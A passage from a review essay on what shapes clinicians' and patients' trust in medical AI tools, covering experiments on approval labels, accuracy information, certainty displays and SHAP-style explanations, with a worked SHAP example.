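Several recent experiments could have included a label but varied something else. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 American physicians written cases that differed in the type of decision, the amount of information about the tool and the tool's recommendation. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot, mostly with nurses, that varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct. In *AI Perceptions,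 Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, participants read one of three clinical scenarios, depending on their day of birth.

Researchers may have avoided the comparison because it seems artificial. A radiologist is unlikely to be offered an unauthorised image reader outside a research project, so she would rarely have to choose between one with clearance and one without. But this objection doesn't apply to software that needs no review, since labelled and unlabelled products can both be on sale, or to endorsements, which are always optional.

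### British clinicians and an NHS stamp of approval

The closest experiment on an official label concerned health apps. Leigh, Ashall-Payne and Andrews (2020), in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Adoption of Mobile Health*, asked 222 British health professionals which of two apps, if either, they would prescribe to a patient. Each made 16 choices between March and June 2019. The apps differed in cost, how many published studies supported them, and whether they had a "stamp of approval" from the National Health Service (NHS). The researchers also varied the patient's age, whether another health professional had recommended the app, and whether the respondent had used it personally.

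The stamp had the largest effect, with a weight of 2.36, compared with 1.28 for a colleague's recommendation, 1.04 for personal use and 0.555 for each published study. Suppose a clinician with average preferences had to choose between an app with the stamp but no studies and one with three studies but no stamp. The first app would score 2.36 − 3 × 0.555 = 0.695 higher, so the clinician would choose it about two thirds of the time.

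Leigh and colleagues conclude that five published studies would match the stamp. Dividing 2.36 by 0.555 gives 4.3, which they evidently rounded up. But no app in the experiment had more than three studies, so the comparison holds only if a fourth and fifth would count for as much as the first. That seems doubtful, since a doctor who has seen three good studies may not care much about two more.

Every professional group, including the 27 nurses, gave the stamp the most weight. The researchers estimated that nurses would spend £1,616 of NHS money for an app with the stamp, compared with about £125 for the whole sample. The nurses' figure reflects the method more than their views. The researchers divided the weight of the stamp by the weight of cost, which was close to zero for nurses because cost hardly affected their choices.

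The stamp's unclear meaning is a bigger problem. Leigh and colleagues acknowledge that the NHS had no standard stamp, and that respondents could have imagined anything from a listing on an NHS website to a badge in an app store. For NHS staff, the stamp was also both an official approval and their employer's endorsement. All three researchers worked for an organisation that reviews health apps and so has an interest in the value of such stamps. They recruited through social media, and 63% of respondents had already recommended apps to patients.

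Prescribing an app also differs from taking diagnostic advice. The patient uses the app at home, and the clinician may never see what it does, so she has little to judge it by besides the label, the studies and her colleagues' opinions. With a diagnostic tool, she can compare each suggestion with her own assessment of the patient, which could make a label less important.

In the AMA survey, fewer than half of doctors said that colleagues' recommendations mattered much to them, whereas in the British experiment a colleague's recommendation had a larger effect than two published studies. The samples and products differ, but clinicians may well be influenced by their colleagues more than they admit or realise.

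### An AI customised for the hospital

The closest evidence on institutional backing for AI comes from a survey at Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US hospital system, in August and September 2024. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians to judge a doctor who prescribes a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three randomly assigned versions: the doctor used generative AI to make the decision, she used it to verify her decision, or AI was not mentioned.

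Participants rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the story did not mention AI, 4.99 when she used AI for verification and 3.79 when she used it as her main aid. Ratings of her competence followed almost the same pattern. The recommended drug was the same in every version, so participants marked her down for using AI, not for a worse decision.

All the participants then rated how much generative AI could help ensure an accurate assessment, and how much a version "customized for Johns Hopkins" could. The general technology averaged 4.30 out of 7 and the customised version 4.96. Yang and colleagues tested each average only against the middle of the scale, but the gap of 0.66 between them is too large to be explained by chance, given the 276 participants and the reported standard deviations.

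This is weak evidence for an effect of endorsement. The same people rated both versions, one after the other, and could easily guess that the customised one was supposed to be better. Clinicians might also reasonably expect more accurate advice from a system customised to fit Johns Hopkins's patients, records and treatment guidelines, and could rate it higher for that reason even if they didn't care whether the hospital recommended it. The ratings measure stated trust, since nobody received advice from either system. The respondents were a small part of a mailing list of about 4,000 people, and all came from one employer.

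The randomised part of the study suggests that a label could matter through its effect on doctors' reputations. If doctors lose standing with their colleagues for using AI, official backing might make the practice look more respectable. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but a future study could do so by adding a sentence about approval to the same story.

### How much clinicians use authorised tools

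Use varies widely among tools with official labels. Hekler and Buettner report that more than 1,000 American clinical sites have LumineticsCore. Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer in tissue samples, also went through De Novo classification, but its use is mostly limited to pilots and studies. Hekler and Buettner attribute this to the particular scanners and digital infrastructure it needs and to uncertainty about who will pay for it.

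Some tools spread without FDA review. Hekler and Buettner list the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection, as exempt decision support software. Hospitals have deployed it even though it performed poorly in outside evaluations and issues frequent alerts. Its exemption looks debatable under current guidance, because sepsis is an emergency and Katten lists time-critical directives among the features that bring software under FDA oversight.

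These examples show that authorisation isn't enough to make a tool widely used, but they can't show how much it helps. Most diagnostic devices can't legally be sold without authorisation, so there is no comparable group of unauthorised products on the market. The exempt products have different uses, use different data and often come built into software hospitals already own. A developer with the money and evidence to obtain authorisation may also have better sales staff and a better product.

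Even a full record of sales or insurance claims would have this problem, and it also wouldn't show whether clinicians followed a tool's advice. For example, a hospital may buy a cleared tool because its lawyers insist on clearance, but its radiologists may ignore half of the tool's suggestions.

### What approval does for patients

Researchers have randomised approval labels in experiments on patients. Bracic and colleagues surveyed 3,000 American adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents imagined having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph, and chose six times between two clinic visits. The visits differed in the AI's performance, its training data, whether a clinician was present, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic (a famous American hospital) or the local hospital had approved or certified the AI.

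In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested labels for a smartwatch and phone app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each of the 340 American participants compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table gives the average change in the probability of choosing an option, in percentage points.

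| Information | Choice of visit (Bracic and colleagues) | Trust in device (Zhu and colleagues) | Use of device (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance instead of worst | 32.5 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Clinician present, or checking the results | 18.4 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Regulatory approval | 11.1 | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Endorsement or certification | 11.1 (Mayo Clinic), 7.8 (local hospital) | 7.3 | 9.0 |

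Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance above a specialist's level mattered nearly three times as much as FDA approval. But their figure for performance, 32.5 points, is the difference between an AI that outperforms a specialist and one that does worse than a general practitioner, which few patients would want. An AI that matches a general practitioner gains 19.1 points over that baseline. Going from there to better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, only slightly more than FDA approval adds.

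The design probably also understates the effect of approval on patients who know nothing else about a tool. Participants always read how well the AI performed, so they had no need to treat approval as a sign of good performance. Approval added 11.1 points on top of that information. Patients in a real clinic seldom see accuracy figures, so they might rely on approval much more.

Zhu and colleagues also showed participants four labels, one at a time, and asked for ratings. The regulatory approval label raised participants' intention to use the device. The odds of a higher rating were 73% higher with the label than without it (odds ratio 1.73). The label showing endorsement by medical experts raised trust in the device's results (odds ratio 1.30).

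Approval and endorsement had almost the same estimated effect on patients' trust in the results. Approval's odds ratio was 1.26, with a confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.64 that just included 1 (no effect), while endorsement's interval of 1.01 to 1.68 just excluded it. This difference is too small to conclude that approval makes patients willing to use a device while endorsement makes them trust it. There is better evidence that approval reduced doubts about the device (odds ratio 0.61).

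The analysis of trust and intended use may understate the effects of approval and endorsement. Zhu and colleagues adjusted for how credible participants found the information on the label, but approval and endorsement had made that information seem more credible, so the adjustment could remove part of their effect.

The evidence so far concerns what people say they would choose, as does *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026). In this 2023 survey, 67% of 982 American adults said that FDA approval of an AI tool for diabetic eye disease was important to them. People who were comfortable with the tool cared more about approval, although the researchers had expected them to care less. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to consider approval important, so an FDA label may not reassure everyone equally.

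Bracic and colleagues described tools as "FDA approved", and Carmona Clavijo and colleagues asked whether it mattered that the FDA "has approved" the tool. The FDA clears nearly all AI devices without approving them in the strict sense, so most developers could not truthfully describe their tools this way. Nobody knows whether "FDA cleared" would impress participants as much.

### Whether clinicians would respond in the same way

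Clinicians, like patients, have reason to value approval because they lack the time and data to test a tool themselves. A doctor might also hope that an official label would protect her if the tool's advice led to harm. Doctors in the AMA survey ranked clear liability rules above every other regulatory action, although a label is not a liability rule.

Zhu and colleagues' results give another reason to expect an effect on clinicians. Approval raised the probability of trusting the device by 25.1 percentage points among participants with high health literacy and 13.6 points among those with low health literacy. The difference was larger for willingness to use the device, which approval raised by 19.9 and 5.8 points respectively. If understanding health information makes people more responsive to approval, clinicians might respond strongly.

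But clinicians may also know more about approval than well-informed patients do, and a doctor who understands that clearance usually means similarity to an older device has less reason to be impressed by it. Clinicians often ask for trials instead. In *Assessing the Views of Professionals, Patients, and Care Partners*, a 2021 survey on computer tools for memory clinics, clinicians said a randomised trial would increase their confidence in such tools. The primary care clinicians in Hendrix's experiment also much preferred trial evidence to observational data. A label might satisfy them if it meant that a tool had succeeded in a trial, but most FDA labels don't mean that.

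The label may also have little effect on a clinician because her hospital has usually chosen the product and checked its legal status before she uses it. If every image-reading tool she can use has clearance, clearance can't help her choose among them, and she may not notice it. Patients in the experiments saw approved and unapproved devices side by side, which made the difference hard to miss.

The most important difference is that the patients chose whether to use a device at all, whereas a clinician must decide in each case whether to follow its advice. The NHS experiment makes it plausible that approval would help persuade clinicians to adopt a tool. It gives much less reason to think that a dermatologist who believes a mole is benign would change her mind because the software that classified it as a melanoma has FDA clearance.

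If a label did make a clinician more willing to rely on the software, it would do so whether the software was right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that patients who saw that a device had regulatory approval were less inclined to seek a second opinion on its results (odds ratio 0.63), which may be a warning sign. That may be reasonable for patients, since a doctor will usually look at the results anyway. But if a label made clinicians check less carefully, their patients would lose the second opinion they are counting on.

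## Telling doctors how a tool was trained and how accurate it is

Doctors often say they judge an AI tool by its test results. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), physicians wanted to know a system's accuracy, its error rates and how far they could rely on its negative results. They also worried that the training data might not represent patients well.

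A developer can describe how a tool was trained and how accurate it is far more easily than it can explain every output, because the same description serves for all patients. In their 2024 protocol, Kim and colleagues proposed testing this kind of description as a possible alternative to explanations. Earlier studies had found that doctors liked explanations, but had not found that explanations changed their decisions overall.

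### What an accuracy figure tells a doctor

Developers often report a tool's AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A tool that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every patient correctly has an AUC of 1. An AUC of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the tool's outputs are right.

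Sensitivity and specificity are easier to interpret, but a doctor can't work out from them alone how likely a particular alert is to be correct. Suppose a tool catches 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the tool flags 45 of them and 95 people without it, so only 32% of its alerts are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 have it, 90% of the alerts are correct. A doctor could therefore have good reason to doubt the tool's alerts in a general practice but act on them in a specialist clinic, where more of the patients have the disease.

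Knowing how a tool was trained helps a doctor judge whether the training data came from patients like hers, which could make her trust the tool less. A rural doctor who reads that a tool was trained on records from one big-city hospital has good reason to be cautious.

### The MedAssist experiment

In a 2026 preprint, Kim and colleagues tested whether doctors are more positive about a fictional tool called MedAssist when they are given a fuller description of it. Between May 2023 and January 2024, 420 doctors read a three-part story about Jess, a 33-year-old woman, and answered questions after each part.

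In the first part, Jess had symptoms of either depression, which might call for an antidepressant, or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which might call for referral to a specialist. The researchers treated prescribing as the riskier decision.

The second part described MedAssist in either five or ten sentences. Both versions covered how the hospital used the tool, how to operate it and which patient records it drew on. The longer version added where the developers built and trained it, what data they used, and its AUC.

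The third part gave MedAssist's output. It either placed Jess in the 52nd percentile for compatibility with the treatment and did not recommend it, or placed Jess in the 95th percentile and recommended it. The doctors then said what they would do and how they felt about the decision.

The software randomised doctors separately for each part. According to the protocol, after each part it sorted them into two groups by their answer to one key question, such as those who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale and those who chose 3 or less. It then used a "biased coin", which gave the next doctor a two-thirds chance of seeing whichever version had had fewer readers so far. This keeps the groups similar in size, so that researchers can study how a doctor's earlier answers affect her later ones. The main results in the preprint come from ordinary regressions that compare doctors who read different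 versions, and don't use those earlier answers.

### What the longer description changed

The table gives the average difference in points on a five-point rating scale, with the p-value in brackets. Kim and colleagues adjusted the p-values because they tested three outcomes, and treated values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Statement the doctors rated | Longer description instead of shorter | Prescribing instead of referral | Prior exposure to AI instead of none |
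|---|---|---|---|
| I am confident in this decision | 0.144 (0.072) | −0.045 (0.266) | 0.042 (0.303) |
| MedAssist's result made me more confident in my decision | −0.024 (1.000) | −0.084 (0.266) | 0.274 (0.021) |
| MedAssist improved the care I could provide | 0.040 (0.513) | −0.084 (0.266) | 0.350 (0.003) |

The longer description had no statistically significant effect on any of the three ratings. It also made no detectable difference to the doctors' other answers about MedAssist, including whether they would use it in their practice and whether they would treat or refer Jess.

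The result for confidence in the decision was close to the threshold for statistical significance. The difference was 0.144, equivalent to one doctor in seven giving an answer one point higher. The researchers tested only for the improvement they had predicted (a one-sided test), and the p-value was 0.024 before adjustment. A two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give about 0.048 before adjustment and 0.14 after it.

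Even if this effect is real, it isn't evidence that doctors relied more on MedAssist, because a doctor can be very confident in a decision to ignore a tool. When asked whether MedAssist's result had made them more confident, doctors who had read the longer text scored slightly lower.

### How much weight the null result can bear

The experiment gives decent evidence against a large effect. The published p-value for the care rating implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.23, so the longer description probably didn't raise that rating by more than about a quarter of a point. A smaller effect remains possible. The researchers chose their sample size to identify the best sequence of versions, not to show that two descriptions work equally well.

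A bigger problem is that the longer text bundled three facts together. A good AUC might have reassured doctors while the details about training put them off, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Every doctor who read the longer text saw the same AUC, so the experiment tests the effect of giving doctors more facts about a tool but can't show whether they would respond differently to a tool that tested well and one that tested badly.

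About 4% of the doctors invited took part, which limits how far the result applies to other doctors. It doesn't undermine the comparison between the two descriptions, because the software assigned the descriptions at random. The outcomes were also self-reported, and a doctor deciding whether to use a tool in her own clinic might study its test results much more closely.

Kim and colleagues suggest that doctors may already have too much information, citing a review that found physicians override more than 90% of drug interaction alerts. In an earlier pilot by the same team, a slightly more detailed description did make patients more comfortable with an AI tool and more confident in its use, and it improved their opinion of the doctor's final decision. Patients may be reassured by the effort to inform them, whereas doctors may want to know what the facts mean for the case in front of them.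 Neither study tested any of these explanations.

The doctors may not have known enough about AI for the extra facts to mean much. Only 12% said they could at least partly explain what AI is and how it works. Kim and colleagues had predicted in the protocol that more detail would help doctors with experience of AI, and would either have no effect on the others or put them off. But experienced doctors responded no more favourably to the longer description than inexperienced ones, though the experiment was probably too small to detect a modest difference between them.

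### Experience with AI and the riskier decision

Doctors' ratings were more clearly linked to their prior exposure to AI than to anything in the tool's description. Kim and colleagues counted doctors as exposed if they had used AI in research or clinical practice, or were quite or extremely familiar with it. These doctors rated MedAssist's effect on their confidence 0.274 points higher than the others did, and its effect on care 0.350 points higher. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.305 points, that its result had contributed to their decision.

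The preprint recommends training doctors in the use of AI, partly because of this finding. The experiment doesn't show that training would have the same effect, because the researchers didn't assign doctors to have experience with AI. Doctors who used AI may already have been more enthusiastic about it, or may have worked in hospitals with better tools. Doctors with AI experience also trusted MedAssist no more than other doctors did, and were no more willing to use it in practice. This is odd, since they credited the tool with improving their care. The researchers' explanation is that experience affected how doctors rated their own work with the tool, not how they rated the tool.

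AI use among doctors has also become much more common since the survey. In the survey, 19% of doctors had used AI in clinical practice, compared with 72% in the AMA's 2026 survey, although the AMA's long list of uses probably accounts for some of the gap.

The three main ratings did not differ significantly by type of decision, but some others did. Doctors considering a prescription trusted MedAssist less to give consistent recommendations (−0.211 points), were less inclined to think its benefits outweighed its risks (−0.179), and reported relying more on their own examination (0.154). Doctors may well be more guarded when a mistake could put a patient on an unnecessary drug. But the two stories also involved different conditions, and doctors might think AI is better suited to spotting ADHD than to choosing a treatment for depression. The p-values for these differences are between 0.027 and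 0.042, and the researchers describe the analyses as exploratory, so some of them may be due to chance.

### Praise and warnings about AI in general

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested how radiologists graded mammograms after hearing AI praised or criticised. They recruited 92 radiologists for two studies. Each radiologist graded both breasts in 15 sets of images on a five-point scale of suspicion, and could click a button to see a grade supposedly suggested by an AI. The researchers had made up these grades, and 8 of the 30 were wrong, mostly by one point.

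In the study of attitudes, researchers randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. One group watched a video in which experts on medical AI described its strengths, another watched a video on its pitfalls, a third saw both sides, and a fourth saw no video. The radiologists tended to follow the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, whichever video they had seen.

This is better evidence about reliance than a rating scale provides, and the warning's failure is worrying because a hospital's short talk on the limits of AI may not prevent overreliance either. But the groups averaged only about 13 radiologists, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The videos also covered medical AI in general. Radiologists who ignore a general warning might still respond to learning that this particular tool gets a quarter of its grades wrong.

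### The experiment that would settle the question

No experiment seems to have given clinicians different accuracy figures for the same tool, although a short search could have missed one. Küper and colleagues gave all their dermatologists the same figure, so they could not measure its effect.

To test directly whether doctors use an accuracy figure, researchers could show every doctor the same cases and the same advice, and tell random groups that the tool was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. If doctors use the figure, the weight of advice should rise with it. Some of the advice would have to be wrong, to show whether a higher figure also increased overreliance. The researchers would also have to deceive some participants, unless they had genuine results from several test sets. Genuine results that differ are quite realistic, since a tool often does better on patients from the hospital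 where it was trained than on patients from elsewhere.

### Showing the tool's certainty in each case

Doctors can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which outputs to doubt. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Some tools deal with this by showing a level of certainty for each patient's result.

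In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists in Munich to judge whether 200 suspicious breast lesions were benign or malignant, and used biopsy results to determine the correct answers. After making their initial judgments, the radiologists saw a heat map from a real model, then the model's prediction and a certainty percentage, and could change their answers.

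The radiologists' accuracy rose from 75.0% without help to 77.8% when they saw all the information. With the heat map alone it rose only to 75.3%, which could easily be chance. The model's accuracy was about 73%, judging by its sensitivity and specificity, so the radiologists did better with it than either did alone. They did this by being selective about which answers to change. Each changed about 21 on average, and 64% of the changes were correct.

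All four said that both the prediction and its certainty affected their trust in it and their willingness to change their minds. A certainty of 70–80%, together with a plausible heat map, was enough to make them reconsider. This is consistent with doctors using certainty to decide which advice to follow, but the only evidence is what four people said about themselves. The researchers showed the prediction and the certainty together and didn't vary the percentage at random, so the gain might have come from the prediction alone. A certainty figure can also mislead doctors if it is inaccurate. If a model is right in only 60% of the cases where its stated certainty is 80%, a doctor who takes that number at face value will follow the model too often.

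### Clinicians using a COVID-19 risk tool

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, conclude that successful deployment of a tool in hospitals depends more on its clinical performance, as judged by experts, and on users' initial attitudes and biases than on how it explains itself. Their experiment can't support the claim about performance, because they gave participants no accuracy figure and, by their own account, did not measure how accurate participants thought the tool was.

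The study did test an explanation. Its participants were 23 health professionals, mostly doctors but including four nurses, who looked after cancer patients with COVID-19. They decided whether to admit or discharge ten fictional patients with help from CORONET, a real tool that scores the likely severity of the illness from 0 to 3 and recommends admission above 1. For the first five patients, they saw only the recommendation and the score. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart of the factors behind the score and a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes.

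The plot also showed something about the model's accuracy, since it included patients who later died but whom the model would have sent home. Most participants (57%) reported no change in their understanding of when and why the tool goes wrong, and 17% said they understood this less well than before, even though these cases might have taught them when to doubt it.

Before using CORONET, 22 of the 23 participants said they would want to know how uncertain a recommendation was, and 20 said they would want to know which factors contributed to it. The difference between the two sets of ratings was not statistically significant, although Wysocki and colleagues present uncertainty as the stronger demand. Those who most wanted to see the contributing factors found the score alone least helpful for making safe decisions. But showing the factors did not significantly change average trust, satisfaction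 or willingness to use the tool. With the explanation, about a third of participants were more satisfied and nearly a quarter were less satisfied.

The researchers also included two patients whom CORONET wrongly recommended discharging, because it considers only COVID-19 and both needed admission for reasons related to their cancer treatment. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong recommendation without the explanation and 11 followed it with the explanation. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations may reduce overreliance, partly because participants who went against the tool took longer to decide when they had an explanation (a median of 84 seconds, compared with 61), but the difference in time was not statistically significant. The two patients also had different complications, and everyone saw the one with the explanation second, after more practice with the tool. The second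 patient's need for admission may also have been easier to spot.

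## Do explanations raise stated trust and acceptance?

Explanations often make clinicians rate an AI tool more favourably, and sometimes make them follow its advice more closely. A 2025 experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* found both effects in the same doctors.

### Ordering blood with and without an explanation

The 63 hospital doctors in the experiment decided how much blood to order for patients about to have surgery, first on their own and then with an AI's advice. Each doctor used three versions of the tool. One gave only the AI's result, another added a SHAP chart of the patient data behind that result, and the third added both the chart and a clinical interpretation that put the explanation into medical terms.

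| Average | Result alone | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 2.97 | 3.63 | 4.08 |

When doctors saw only the AI's result, they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's. When they also saw a SHAP chart and an interpretation in medical terms, they moved nearly three quarters of the way. Adding the chart accounted for about half of that increase, and adding the interpretation to the chart accounted for the rest.

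The ratings rose at each step as well. Satisfaction with the result alone was low, as might be expected when doctors had no explanation to be satisfied with. Their willingness to use the system often is a fairer comparison, and it rose from neutral to clearly positive. Doctors also felt more confident using the system (2.75, 3.30 and 3.49 out of 5). The extra material didn't make the system seem more complicated, as all three versions scored just under 2 out of 5 for unnecessary complexity.

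Senior doctors responded at least as strongly as junior ones. Weight of advice rose from 0.34 to 0.73 among the 11 faculty members and from 0.51 to 0.73 among the 43 residents, who were still training as specialists. It changed least among the nine fellows, who had already given the result alone a weight of 0.61.

Among the 20 doctors from surgical departments, trust scores rose about as much as everyone else's, from 25.1 to 30.9, but weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance. In the emergency department, it rose from 0.43 to 0.83. With groups this small, surgeons may not really differ from their colleagues, but a large rise in stated trust can come with little change in reliance, as it did here.

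None of the doctors saw the clinical interpretation without the SHAP chart, so those few sentences in medical terms might have worked just as well alone. The doctors could also compare the three versions and guess which one the researchers expected them to prefer, which may have inflated the ratings.

Even without an explanation, these doctors gave AI advice about five times as much weight as the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study did. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that dermatologists have firm opinions about whether a mole looks malignant, while doctors ordering blood are estimating a quantity and may welcome a second estimate. If so, the type of decision could affect reliance more than the explanation does.

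### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the inputs. Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis from two inputs, heart rate and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen). If the model's average prediction is 10% and its prediction for this patient is 44%, SHAP divides the extra 34 percentage points between the two inputs.

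The software works out what the model would predict from each input alone. Say that it predicts 30% from lactate alone and 16% from heart rate alone. How much credit an input gets then depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 30 − 10 = 20 points | 44 − 30 = 14 points |
| Heart rate first | 44 − 16 = 28 points | 16 − 10 = 6 points |
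| Average (the SHAP value) | 24 points | 10 points |

The two inputs reinforce each other in this model, so whichever comes second adds more. SHAP deals with this by averaging over both orders, and the results always add up to the full difference (24 + 10 = 34). The rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a fair way of dividing a joint payoff among players. For a model with n inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

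φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the prediction from those inputs alone. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software for larger models uses shortcuts or estimates the average from a sample.

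Most models can't make a prediction with an input missing, so SHAP software usually substitutes values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. An input's SHAP value therefore depends on which patients are used. A moderately raised lactate may get a large SHAP value if they are healthy, but a small one if they are in intensive care.

### Why the chart may need translating

A doctor who sees "lactate +24, heart rate +10" knows what drove the model's estimate, but not whether this lactate is dangerously high, what might have caused it, or what to do next. She also can't conclude that lowering the heart rate would make the patient safer, because a drug that slowed the heart might reduce the model's estimate by several points while leaving the infection untreated.

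In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, staff who treat heart disease strongly supported SHAP charts and liked the colours and bars, which gave them a quick overview. Several found the units and axis labels unclear until they were given a brief explanation, and some wanted the chart to show normal ranges. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which describes a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians don't understand SHAP values well enough without a spoken explanation.

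One clinician in the heart disease interviews was pleased that the chart gave the most weight to the blood test he or she expected. This is a sensible check, since a model that relied on something irrelevant would deserve suspicion. However, a model can use the right blood test and still be wrong about the patient.

A doctor can answer more of her questions with a clinical interpretation. She might read, for example, that high lactate and a fast heart rate together suggest poor circulation, and that she should look for infection or bleeding. However, the model may have learned only that these numbers tend to precede sepsis, in which case the medical reasoning doesn't describe how the model reached its estimate. The doctors ordering blood may have followed the advice more closely because the interpretation gave them a good medical argument for it, without understanding the model any better.

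A SHAP chart is only one possible explanation of a prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* examined how Australian critical care clinicians respond when different methods give different explanations of the same prediction. A doctor who sees only one method's output cannot tell whether another method would have ranked a different input as most important.

### Physicians and a risk calculator

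Doctors may want explanations partly so they can pass them on to patients. Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, asked physicians about an imaginary tool that estimated the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, the physicians saw the estimate presented in different ways, with a treatment recommendation such as discharging the patient. The researchers measured trust by what the physicians intended to do.

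*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that explainability was strongly associated with how well the 170 participating physicians understood the tool and how much they trusted it. Intended behaviour is arguably a better measure than a trust rating because it requires the doctor to commit to a course of action. But she might follow a recommendation to discharge a patient only because she would have discharged the patient anyway.

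The survey is also the source of Hendrix's figure that 88% of physicians favour explainable AI. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* points out that Diprose and colleagues didn't ask physicians whether they would give up some accuracy for a tool that explains its output. The clinicians in Hendrix's own experiment had to make that choice and still valued explanation highly.

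### Explanation, treatment advice and a required signature

Features other than a tool's explanation could also affect trust in it. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans (2025) varied three features of AI Med Predict, a fictional tool that estimates a hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours. The 292 participants in Germany each read one of eight versions between late 2022 and summer 2023.

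Half of the versions explained the risk score by listing the patient data behind it, such as vital signs, recent procedures and laboratory results, while the others gave only the score. Half gave detailed advice, such as changing a catheter, and linked to treatment guidelines, while the others recommended prevention only in general terms. Half required the user to sign for the prediction and the planned response.

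The explanation raised trust by about half a point on a five-point scale (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.76). This is substantial, since most participants were within about two thirds of a point of the average, 3.28. Detailed treatment advice raised trust by about half as much (0.26). The signature made no detectable difference to trust, but it made participants feel that the tool threatened their professional role, for example by reducing their control over decisions.

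Ackerhans concludes that explanations also increase this sense of threat, perhaps because they make the system's abilities more obvious. The evidence for this is weak, because the increase appears only in an analysis that adjusts for how much participants trusted the tool. Without the adjustment, the explained and unexplained versions differed by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. This overall difference is probably more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to include explanations, and it is small enough to give little reason for concern.

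Of the 292 participants, 278 were medical students, eight were physicians and six were nursing professionals. Students have less experience to check an explanation against, so a plausible one might persuade them more easily. The senior doctors in the blood experiment also responded well to explanations, which suggests the effect may not be limited to beginners. But Ackerhans measured only stated trust, and the participants did not treat anyone or revise a decision after seeing the score.

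### Physicians, nurses and three kinds of explanation

Brown and colleagues tested explanations on 39 nurses and physicians who look after seriously ill patients. The participants assessed five patients with help from a real model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care. For each patient, they saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule. The rule listed conditions, such as a heart rate above 92 and a breathing rate above 20, that were enough to keep the prediction high almost regardless of the patient's other data.

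After each explanation, participants rated their agreement that it had increased their trust in the model's predictions, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The average rating was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules, all between neutral and "I agree somewhat". Participants also rated attributions highest on whether they understood the explanation and whether it helped them understand the model.

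These ratings are weaker evidence than a comparison with a version that gave no explanations. Brown and colleagues asked people whether an explanation had increased their trust, and participants may agree out of politeness even if their trust hasn't changed. The study also included a more objective measure, in which participants ranked the five pieces of patient data they thought best indicated danger and could revise the ranking after each explanation. On average they changed 0.68 positions, so the explanations had a small influence on their thinking.

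Physicians considered explanations more important after working through the five patients than before, while nurses' views didn't change. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians can use an explanation when they make a diagnosis or plan treatment, whereas nurses more often follow a set protocol that an explanation is unlikely to alter. They cite earlier research in which nurses wanted to learn from explanations what to do, while physicians wanted to understand the patient's condition.

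The difference between the professions may be smaller than it appears. The change for nurses and physicians combined was not statistically significant, and with so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change among nurses. Profession also had no detectable effect on how much the explanations increased trust. Explanations may therefore increase nurses' trust in a tool even if nurses don't come to consider explanations more important.

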